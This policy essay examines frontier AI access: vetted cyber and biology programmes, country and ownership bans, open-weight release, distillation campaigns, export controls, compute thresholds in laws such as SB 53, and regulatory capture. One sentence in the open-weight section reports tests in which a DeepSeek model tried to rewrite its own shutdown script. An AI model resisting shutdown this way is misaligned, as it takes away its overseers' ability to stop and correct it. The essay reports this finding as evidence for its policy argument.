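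Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 participants in its Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June 2026 it added 150 more, including power, water and healthcare organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). That October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a broader scheme with three levels of access and acknowledged that the safeguards on the company's generally available models "block most cyber work".

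OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. The lower one, Blue, relaxes safeguards for tasks such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Red adds specialised models that can develop exploits. Blue doesn't relax safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, so many vetted defenders still use older models or accept the standard filters.

Biologists have had to wait longer. Even after the August update, Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that professionals could not yet use it for drug development. It then worked with the US government to set up a programme that gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.1, and enrolled the first participants.

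Approved accounts are a new target for thieves because they give more help than ordinary ones. OpenAI therefore requires physical security keys, and Anthropic is phasing in similar sign-in rules. The provider also has to pay people to judge applications, and applicants have to wait. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, which can be longer than an attack lasts, since the intruders at Hugging Face moved through its systems over a weekend.

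The rules leave out several kinds of legitimate user. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest level at either company. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, says the company may reject an organisation if it cannot verify what the organisation does, or if a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. For the highest level, it reviews each new applicant together with the US government. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations, although Anthropic said it was working to add foreign ones. Price also keeps some users out. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI offered $1 billion in credits for defenders who could not afford Daybreak.

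Under Anthropic's October rules, an approved security company can use the model on its own systems. With separate permission, its staff can also use it to do security work for clients. But Anthropic was not yet accepting applications from companies that wanted to build the model into a product, such as a scanner that clients operate themselves. This restriction has a clear security reason, because Anthropic would not have vetted the product's users. But Anthropic also sells its own scanner, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1. A firm with a competing scanner could reasonably complain that a competitor decides who is safe enough to build on the model.

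### Bans by country and owner

Unlike vetting of individual applicants, a ban by country excludes everyone in a group regardless of what they intend to do. Anthropic has long refused to serve some countries, including China, but Chinese companies continued to use its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those countries, wherever it operates.

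Anthropic argues on security grounds that China's government can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services, and that a subsidiary in another country would find such pressure hard to resist. A harmless customer could thus become a channel to a hostile state. But Anthropic also gives a competitive reason in the same announcement, warning that these companies could use distillation to improve their own AI and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries.

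Ownership is a crude filter. Anthropic's ban shuts out a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore that has nothing to do with espionage, but allows a company with 49% Chinese ownership. It also does nothing to stop a lone terrorist in a country Anthropic serves. The ban makes most sense against a state that can pressure companies, and least against the individuals and small groups for whom a chatbot may be the only source of expert help.

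The ban costs Anthropic sales. It could affect companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to the Financial Times, as cited by The Decoder. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a US Senate subcommittee that December that no other frontier company had gone as far (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*), so competitors could still serve the subsidiaries Anthropic had turned away. Giving up that revenue suggests that the security concern is sincere. But Chhabra also told the senators that American models should not help Chinese-controlled platforms spread around the world, so the company was openly trying to hold back commercial rivals as well as spies.

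Governments can also impose bans. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that a US directive in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic complied by taking both models offline. A ban based on nationality reaches further than one based on location or ownership, since it would cover a foreign engineer at an American hospital.

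Countries affected by such restrictions suspect a commercial motive. Pakistan's representative told the Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan also has a stake in the matter, as a founding member of an AI cooperation organisation that China launched that July. Bans also shield local companies from foreign competition. OpenAI doesn't offer its products in China either, and Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) credits their absence with spurring the growth of models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. American providers can't filter requests to those models or suspend their users.

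## Open-weight models and distillation: where one rule divides developers

Many of those Chinese models are open-weight, so their developers can't filter requests or suspend users either, except on their own websites. A hosted model's filter runs on the provider's computers, so someone who downloads the weights gets only the model. The developer can publish a filter with the weights, and a hospital would probably install it, but a hostile actor would leave it off. Account bans have no effect because a downloaded model needs no account. The developer also can't recall the model, since it doesn't know who holds copies and can't delete them.

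A provider that hosts its model can fix a weakness in its safeguards for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version, and anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that current rules are not equipped for open-weight releases, and proposes several levels of release instead of a choice between open and closed.

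A law can therefore ban open release without mentioning it. Suppose it requires every frontier developer to filter dangerous requests, close the accounts of people who misuse its model, and be able to withdraw a model within a day. Alder, the hypothetical company with a hosted model, already does all this. Birch, which publishes its weights, could comply only by no longer publishing them. But both companies can carry out duties that end at release, such as testing for dangerous abilities. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* makes the same distinction. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that every developer should reduce foreseeable risks whether or not it publishes its weights.

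Companies that run open models for other people keep some control over their use, because they can filter requests and close accounts. Many users of the largest models would depend on such companies. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a single AI chip holds, so most users would rent access from a company with enough machines. A rule for these hosts would stop some amateurs, but not a state or a rich gang with its own hardware, nor anyone content with a smaller model that runs on a desktop computer.

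### Safeguards inside the weights

Developers can also try to make the weights less useful to an attacker. Trained refusals do this poorly because the dangerous knowledge stays in the model. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text before the model can learn it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested this on models of 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models performed much worse on tests of knowledge about biological threats, but normally on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on dangerous text, over ten times more than models with earlier kinds of built-in safeguard. But they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. They were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3.

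Larger models may respond even better to filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power, and the effect grew with model size. A developer filtering out dangerous biology would have to decide how much legitimate biology to lose with it. Filtering is less suited to hacking than to biology, because hacking skill comes largely from general coding skill, as Anthropic's researchers concluded about Mythos Preview.

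Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. *Estimating worst-case frontier risks of open-weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and added at most a little to what existing open models offered in biology. A regulator could require this kind of test without banning open release. But when a new model is compared with existing open models, each more capable release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases can pass the test even if they add up to a large one.

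### How close the open models are, and what their makers disclose

By December 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones, though the gap varied by task. Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that visitors see, within a day of its release. It was the first Chinese model to do so, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Kyle Chan, in *Why Washington Fears China's Open Source AI*, judged it almost as good as the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both since released stronger ones. But skill at building web pages is a poor guide to how much a model would help someone make a weapon, so a regulator would need uplift trials of the open models themselves.

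In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. An American or European rule on release would not bind the developers of these models in China.

Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing, found in its 2026 report that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the year to June 2026. Thorbecke (2026) uses the figure in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* to argue that Beijing should demand more of its own industry before it helps to set global rules. The measure is fairly generous, since it would count a developer that published results for one model and none for the next, but some of the other five may have run tests and kept the results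 private.

Poor safety practice also occurs outside China and among closed models. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to the American company xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came last. Chinese institutions have also criticised models' safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in November 2025 a think tank under China's industry ministry published tests in which most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

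Some Chinese developers have begun to treat publishing a model's weights as a separate decision from offering the model as a hosted service. Z.ai released its model GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Wagner and Lindblad (2026), in *AI Safety in China*. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy that requires a second approval before the company releases the weights of a model it has approved for its own website. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model anyone can already download and with the leading closed models, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). About a week before the policy was published, Concordia reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. That test concerned loss of control rather than misuse, but it illustrates why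 approval for a hosted service shouldn't automatically cover the weights. As with Anthropic's thresholds, the company that wants to release the model also applies the policy.

DeepSeek presents openness as good for research and the economy. Openness can also help a developer commercially, for example by making an obscure laboratory famous. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that, according to technicians at Moonshot, their research team favoured open release while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. Developers may therefore cite science or safety when they are choosing between open and closed release for commercial reasons.

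### Arguments over release

The main argument for restricting release is that release is irreversible. A government that wrongly holds back a model can allow it a month later, losing a month's benefits, but it can't recall the copies of a model it wrongly allows. Supporters of restriction also point to the number of developers now publishing capable models. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven in China and calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to US national security.

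Closed developers benefit commercially from restrictions on open-weight models, and their arguments against these models aren't always about safety. An OpenAI official called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because, in his view, they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value, and that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread.

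The case for open release rests partly on competition. Few universities, start-ups or governments can build a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend on a closed one. An article in the law and security policy journal Just Security warns that shutting down American open models would probably not slow China but would move the world's users to Chinese models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* provides some evidence for this, reporting that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025 and that Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen.

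Open models also make it easier to work on defence independently. Hugging Face needed one to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder than those who study defence to get special access from closed providers. Yet defenders need to understand attacks, and with an open model they don't have to ask for access from a company whose product they may want to criticise.

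Openness also limits concentrated power. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questions whether a few companies should control the most powerful AI systems. He also doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious actors elsewhere. Stoica co-founded Databricks, which helps businesses build on open models, so he too has a commercial interest. Many American technology companies, large and small, objected when the Trump administration floated a ban on Chinese open-weight models, as KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* reports.

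The strength of these arguments depends on what a particular release would add. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another mainly hurts its developer and users. That argument fails for the first open model with a new dangerous ability, because attackers have nothing comparable to download before its release.

### Defending in the time before capabilities spread

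Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, made a broader case against restriction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that governments can't keep a capability scarce for long, because the cost of reaching it falls quickly. She says they should instead build defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a leading developer first reaches a capability and when it becomes widely available.

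Gains in training efficiency support her argument. If the computing needed to reach a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, as it did until 2023, a model that now takes 10,000 chips to train would take about 160 in four years. Regulators who began by watching a handful of companies would have to watch thousands of ordinary buyers, and the surveillance would become more intrusive.

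The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave selected companies a head start on repairs, much as Toner recommends, so it is a partial test of that approach. The head start was useful but probably too short for many of them. Kimi K3 came out three months later, though its coding score doesn't show that it could match Mythos Preview at writing exploits. A cloud company can install a repair within days, but a hospital may run the same scanner for ten years and rarely update its software.

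The buffer also exists only if the leading developer holds its model back. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, defenders would have had no head start. Toner's argument therefore counts against permanent denial but is compatible with delay. A legislator might let developers publish a model a year after a comparable one became available in hosted form. Birch would then survive, but the models it gave away would always be about a year behind the ones Alder sold.

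In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deny dangerous AI capabilities to rogue actors, as they already do with the materials for weapons of mass destruction. Governments may be unable to build defences against some harms in time, and biology is the strongest example. A software company can write one fix and send it to every customer, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to manufacture and deliver, while the disease spreads. Governments could use a buffer of several months to make DNA suppliers screen their orders, but they could hardly prepare vaccines against pathogens that nobody has identified.

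This reply justifies stricter treatment of a few biological capabilities better than it justifies a general limit on open models. Even for those capabilities, it relies on expected uplift, since the largest laboratory trial so far found no clear gain for novices in completing the work. If costs keep falling, denying access only gives governments more time to prepare, so they need the defences either way.

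Restriction burdens open-weight developers and their users, while Toner's approach burdens taxpayers, DNA suppliers and the owners of old computer systems. Open-weight developers have a commercial reason to prefer Toner's approach, and closed developers have one to prefer restriction.

### Distillation

Closed developers face a related problem in distillation, which lets a rival copy some of a model's ability without obtaining the weights. The rival collects the stronger model's answers to many questions, such as programming problems, and any reasoning the model displays. It then discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest, avoiding much of the expensive trial and error behind the original. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

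Copying a rival's model through distillation takes many queries. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with Claude, and Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

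In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting material from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Their paper, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where a customer is. The agencies accept that distillation is legitimate in general, but they object to its scale in these cases and to the evasion of regional restrictions and terms of use.

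Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources, and those came out in August and September 2025. It also accuses Moonshot of distilling gpt-oss-20b, among other models, though OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to adapt. These problems weaken particular charges more than the general charge of distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all reported distillation attacks months earlier, though all three are interested parties.

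China's embassy rejected a similar White House accusation in April as baseless, according to Particle News' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distillation to Copy US AI Models*. In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. American developers have also trained on other people's work without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the Chinese defence doesn't address the use of fraudulent accounts, which distillation does not require.

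The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The advisory calls it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and one American official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. Blocking distillation would slow China considerably if the American account is right, but it would have less effect if the other account is right, and Chinese laboratories would still produce strong open models.

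The security argument against distillation is that a copy can gain the original model's abilities without its safeguards, as the White House warned in the April memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the copier then publishes the weights, a terrorist can get some of a hosted model's help without its filters. Distillation can also reduce a developer's need for the computing power that US chip controls are meant to deny it.

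The commercial argument is that a rival can undercut a product it did not pay to develop. The advisory warns of a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", and the abilities it lists for DeepSeek include legal work, creative writing and coaching. Those matter more to customers than to terrorists, although the list also includes agentic functions, which hackers could use. If a company in an allied country distilled Claude and kept strong safeguards on the copy, most of the security case would disappear, but Anthropic would still lose customers and its terms would still forbid the copying.

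The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use and share their findings with one another. A bill in Congress would make this sharing easier. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which spoils the copied data without alerting the copier. But an honest customer who was wrongly suspected would pay for worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic faced the same objection over Fable 5's hidden limits.

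### What export controls can still reach

An export control works by requiring a supplier to get a licence before handing over goods. The US imposed one by order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The order worked because Anthropic still controlled access. The same order on published weights would not disable copies already abroad.

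Khawam thinks export controls can still help with open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Before publication, a government can require a licence for the weights. After publication, it can restrict the chips and cloud services that run large models, or punish the developer to try to influence its next release. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that by July 2026 Washington seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to its Entity List. A listing restricts what American companies may sell to the named firm, but it doesn't remove that firm's models from anyone's computer. A ban on using the models would mainly affect businesses that obey the law.

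US rules have tended not to restrict published models. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of certain advanced closed models but excluded any that a developer had made public, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. The next administration withdrew the rule that May. The exclusion reflected officials' inability to control a public file, but it also put the burden on companies that guarded their weights. Restricting open models would also favor some developers over others. Another article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check every recipient's identity. This would end open access and do little about misuse at home.

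On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls, which would add 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The AI entries include language models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. It also reports that the commerce ministry says the draft is partly meant to prevent misuse.

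Foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website or app, but they would need Beijing's approval to run it on servers abroad, as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains. This favours hosted services, which the Chinese provider controls. A foreign hospital that wanted to run the model in its own building to keep its records there would need approval. The distinction has a security rationale, since a provider can stop misuse only on machines it controls. It also gives Beijing leverage over countries that have built on Chinese models. A column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), interprets the draft as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now.

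So far Beijing has seen more advantage than danger in open release. It tolerated the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* suggests that it did so partly because such models bring goodwill and influence. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to an account affiliated with Chinese state television.

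## How the scope of a law decides which developers carry the burden

The rules on release and distillation divide developers by how they distribute their models. A law on frontier AI must also define which developers it covers, and competitors care about that as much as about the duties it imposes. Lawmakers have mostly used three triggers to decide who is covered: the computing power used in training, the company's revenue, and the model's measured capability.

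### Three triggers and four laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to produce a model. For the main stage of training, engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model that uses 500 billion parameters to process each of 33 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations. The developer chooses both numbers, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins.

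The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and places extra duties on the model's provider. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, explains that the European authorities can also designate a model trained with less compute.

California's SB 53, now in force, starts ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, must publish a report when releasing a new one. The most demanding duties apply only to developers whose gross revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the National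 Law Review. These larger developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to a California Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standard for these documents, but a developer has to explain whether and how it manages the risks.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. Both resemble California's law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three as enacted by October. Some of their duties differ. For example, RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, and only Illinois requires an outside evaluation. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the state laws.

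No state has yet relied on capability alone, but a bill by US Senator Mark Warner would. It defines a frontier model by what the model can do instead of a fixed amount of compute, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. A pending Michigan bill would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

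### Three developers

Alder, the hypothetical company that sells a hosted model, trained it with 4 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $10 billion a year. Cedar, a start-up with revenue of $50 million, found an efficient way to train a model for biologists with only 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Cedar's model would help a novice make a biological weapon as much as Alder's would if Alder's safeguards were removed. Elm, a foreign company with revenue of $200 million, publishes the weights of a similarly dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. It has no staff or property in the United States or the EU.

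| Trigger | Alder | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²⁵ | Caught | Missed | Caught, but hard to punish |
| Compute above 10²⁶ | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Revenue above $500 million | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Measured capability | Caught | Caught, if someone tests the model | Caught if someone tests the model, but hard to punish |

A law would cover Alder under any of the triggers. It would cover Cedar only under a capability trigger, although an official could also designate Cedar's model under the EU's rules. Elm can ignore an American fine.

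A capability trigger measures the danger itself, but it is complicated and hard to apply before training begins. Those are drawbacks under SB 53, which requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to prefer ones that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A developer learns what a model can do only after paying to train it, and experts may disagree about the result. Someone also has to test many models to find out which ones the law covers.

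A compute threshold is simple and predictable, but outsiders can't see a developer's records to check it. Revenue appears in company accounts, but it doesn't measure danger, and a revenue threshold lags behind a company's growth. For example, a company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not take on California's heavier duties until 2028.

### How a compute threshold ages

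On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts.

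SB 53 probably still applies to Anthropic, because Kaplan wrote of most models, not all. Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the LessWrong discussion, thinks the largest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. One model above that threshold is enough for the law to cover its developer. But the law requires a published report for each frontier model, so a Claude model below the threshold could be exempt. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a company that preferred secrecy could release an equally capable model without one.

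The episode also shows how hard it is for outsiders to verify how much compute a model used. Nesov had earlier guessed that one family of Claude models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He now thinks several of them fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. If so, his guess was at least three times too high for those models.

Kaplan attributes the low figures to better training methods, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). At the pace of efficiency gains seen until 2023, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. Chips also get cheaper and companies spend more on them, so more developers cross any fixed threshold, as Orrick warned when California passed its law. An old threshold can therefore cover models that have become ordinary and miss dangerous ones that were trained more efficiently.

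A raw count of compute also misses differences in how developers use it. Radar Digital gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index once training was complete. SB 53 counts the compute used in the later stages, which produce such gains, but it gives every operation the same weight, regardless of how much it adds to what the model can do.

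When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the 10²⁶ threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models. A legislator in 2025 could still reasonably have accepted that risk in return for a test that developers could apply in advance.

### Fixed costs and exempt firms

Lowering the threshold would catch more efficient models, but also smaller companies. Suppose complying with a law costs $5 million a year in staff, tests and audits. Most of this cost is fixed, because testing whether a model helps with a biological weapon takes about as much work for a thousand users as for a hundred million. Alder would pay 0.05% of its $10 billion revenue, and a company exactly at California's $500 million line would pay 1%. Cedar would pay 10% of its $50 million, and might have to drop the model or sell itself to Alder.

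In July 2025 a committee of the California Assembly added a revenue threshold of $100 million to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the final law raised it to $500 million. A start-up that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations still has to publish a report, but one like Cedar, which uses less compute than that, has no duties under the law.

That exemption leaves a gap because a hostile actor can choose which model to use. Suppose ten companies sell equally dangerous models, and a law makes nine of them block every harmful request. Even if the law covered 99% of all customers, a terrorist who knew about the tenth company could use its model instead. The exempt company may also have nobody watching for suspicious accounts.

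As with open release, the gap matters most when attackers can't already get comparable help elsewhere. Few start-ups are now likely to be the first developer outside the large companies with a model that offers such help, but falling training costs will put more of them in that position.

### Regulatory capture

The large companies that can best afford compliance have also helped shape the laws. Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms shape rules to serve their own interests rather than the public's. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation, partly because a government can keep new competitors out. A few firms gain a great deal from a favourable rule and can pay for lobbyists, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it. Metcalf's 2025 paper *AI Safety and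 Regulatory Capture* applies the idea to AI and warns that companies can use safety rules, which have wide public support, against their competitors.

Regulators also depend on companies for knowledge. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), SB 53 relies on frontier developers to design their own risk practices, because they have much of the expertise, and lets government bodies check their claims. This is sensible when legislators lack that expertise, but it also lets the leading companies decide what normal practice is.

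Large firms can capture regulation by pushing for heavy rules that smaller rivals can't afford, or by weakening rules that would have cost them money. Support for a law doesn't prove a company's motive, since a company that cares about safety and one that wants to burden its rivals could both back the same bill. A company's position is better evidence of its motive when it asks for a rule that would hurt its own business, or resists one that would improve safety at its expense.

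### The record up to 2025

In 2023 OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models, which would have kept out any developer that could not get a licence. No American state adopted licensing. The strictest state bill to pass a legislature, California's SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Companies fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since written that he had mixed feelings about the bill.

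The laws that followed, SB 53 and RAISE, were milder and contain no shutdown requirement. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 and then removed it, and New York dropped a similar requirement after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and those close to industry practice became law.

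This record fits the second kind of capture better than the first. SB 53 mostly requires the leading companies to keep publishing safety policies they had already promised at the Seoul summit. It exempts smaller firms from the most expensive duties, so it is poorly suited to driving them out of the market. The law still has some value for safety, because a company can't rewrite a statute the way it can rewrite its own policy.

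Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the first laws were mild because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly how the dangers would appear, and detailed laws might have imposed pointless work while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure first and helped to pass the California, New York and Illinois laws. The argument is plausible, since Anthropic found the same problem in its own safety policy, but it also favoured laws that placed little burden on Anthropic.

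### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in 2026

The companies' requests became more demanding after Claude Mythos Preview showed what a frontier model could do in cyberattacks. OpenAI published its plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026, and Anthropic followed eight days later with its *Advanced AI Framework*. Both plans involve outside checks, and OpenAI's gives a central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models.

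| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of the most capable models, with no figure given | Developers that train above 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Outside checks | Annual audits, and a CAISI evaluation before release | Regular reviews by an independent evaluator, who publishes the findings |
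| Power to stop a model | None | Several options, from fines to restrictions on models already in use |
| State laws on the same risks | Replaced by the federal law | Replaced only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals |

The two companies already did much of this. Both published safety policies and let CAISI test models before release. Requiring these practices by law would have added little to their burden, but it would have imposed that burden on any large competitor that had skipped them.

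Other parts of Anthropic's (2026) framework would have placed a considerable burden on Anthropic itself. The framework includes penalties that rise with a company's global revenue, and evaluators who could publicly contradict the company's account of a model's risks. The government might also forbid a company to release new models until it corrected a violation. The lower compute threshold would cover many of the models that California's law could miss, including Anthropic's own. But Anthropic presented the power to block models as a menu of possible approaches and suggested that governments could begin with a lighter one, which leaves it free to support a weak version later.

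The framework also has features that suit Anthropic. It would create a channel for developers to report distillation to the government and to one another, which would help protect Anthropic's product from copying. The spending test would cover a well-funded challenger before it had earned much, though that challenger might well be building a dangerous model.

OpenAI's plan would have required it to pay for audits and wait for CAISI, but it limited the company's risk. CAISI could recommend changes without blocking a release, and if CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's plan and observes that policymakers would still have to build most of what OpenAI's plan needs to work, including the definitions of its thresholds.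 OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. That makes sense for security, but a foreign developer like Elm would lose a large group of customers unless someone evaluated its model.

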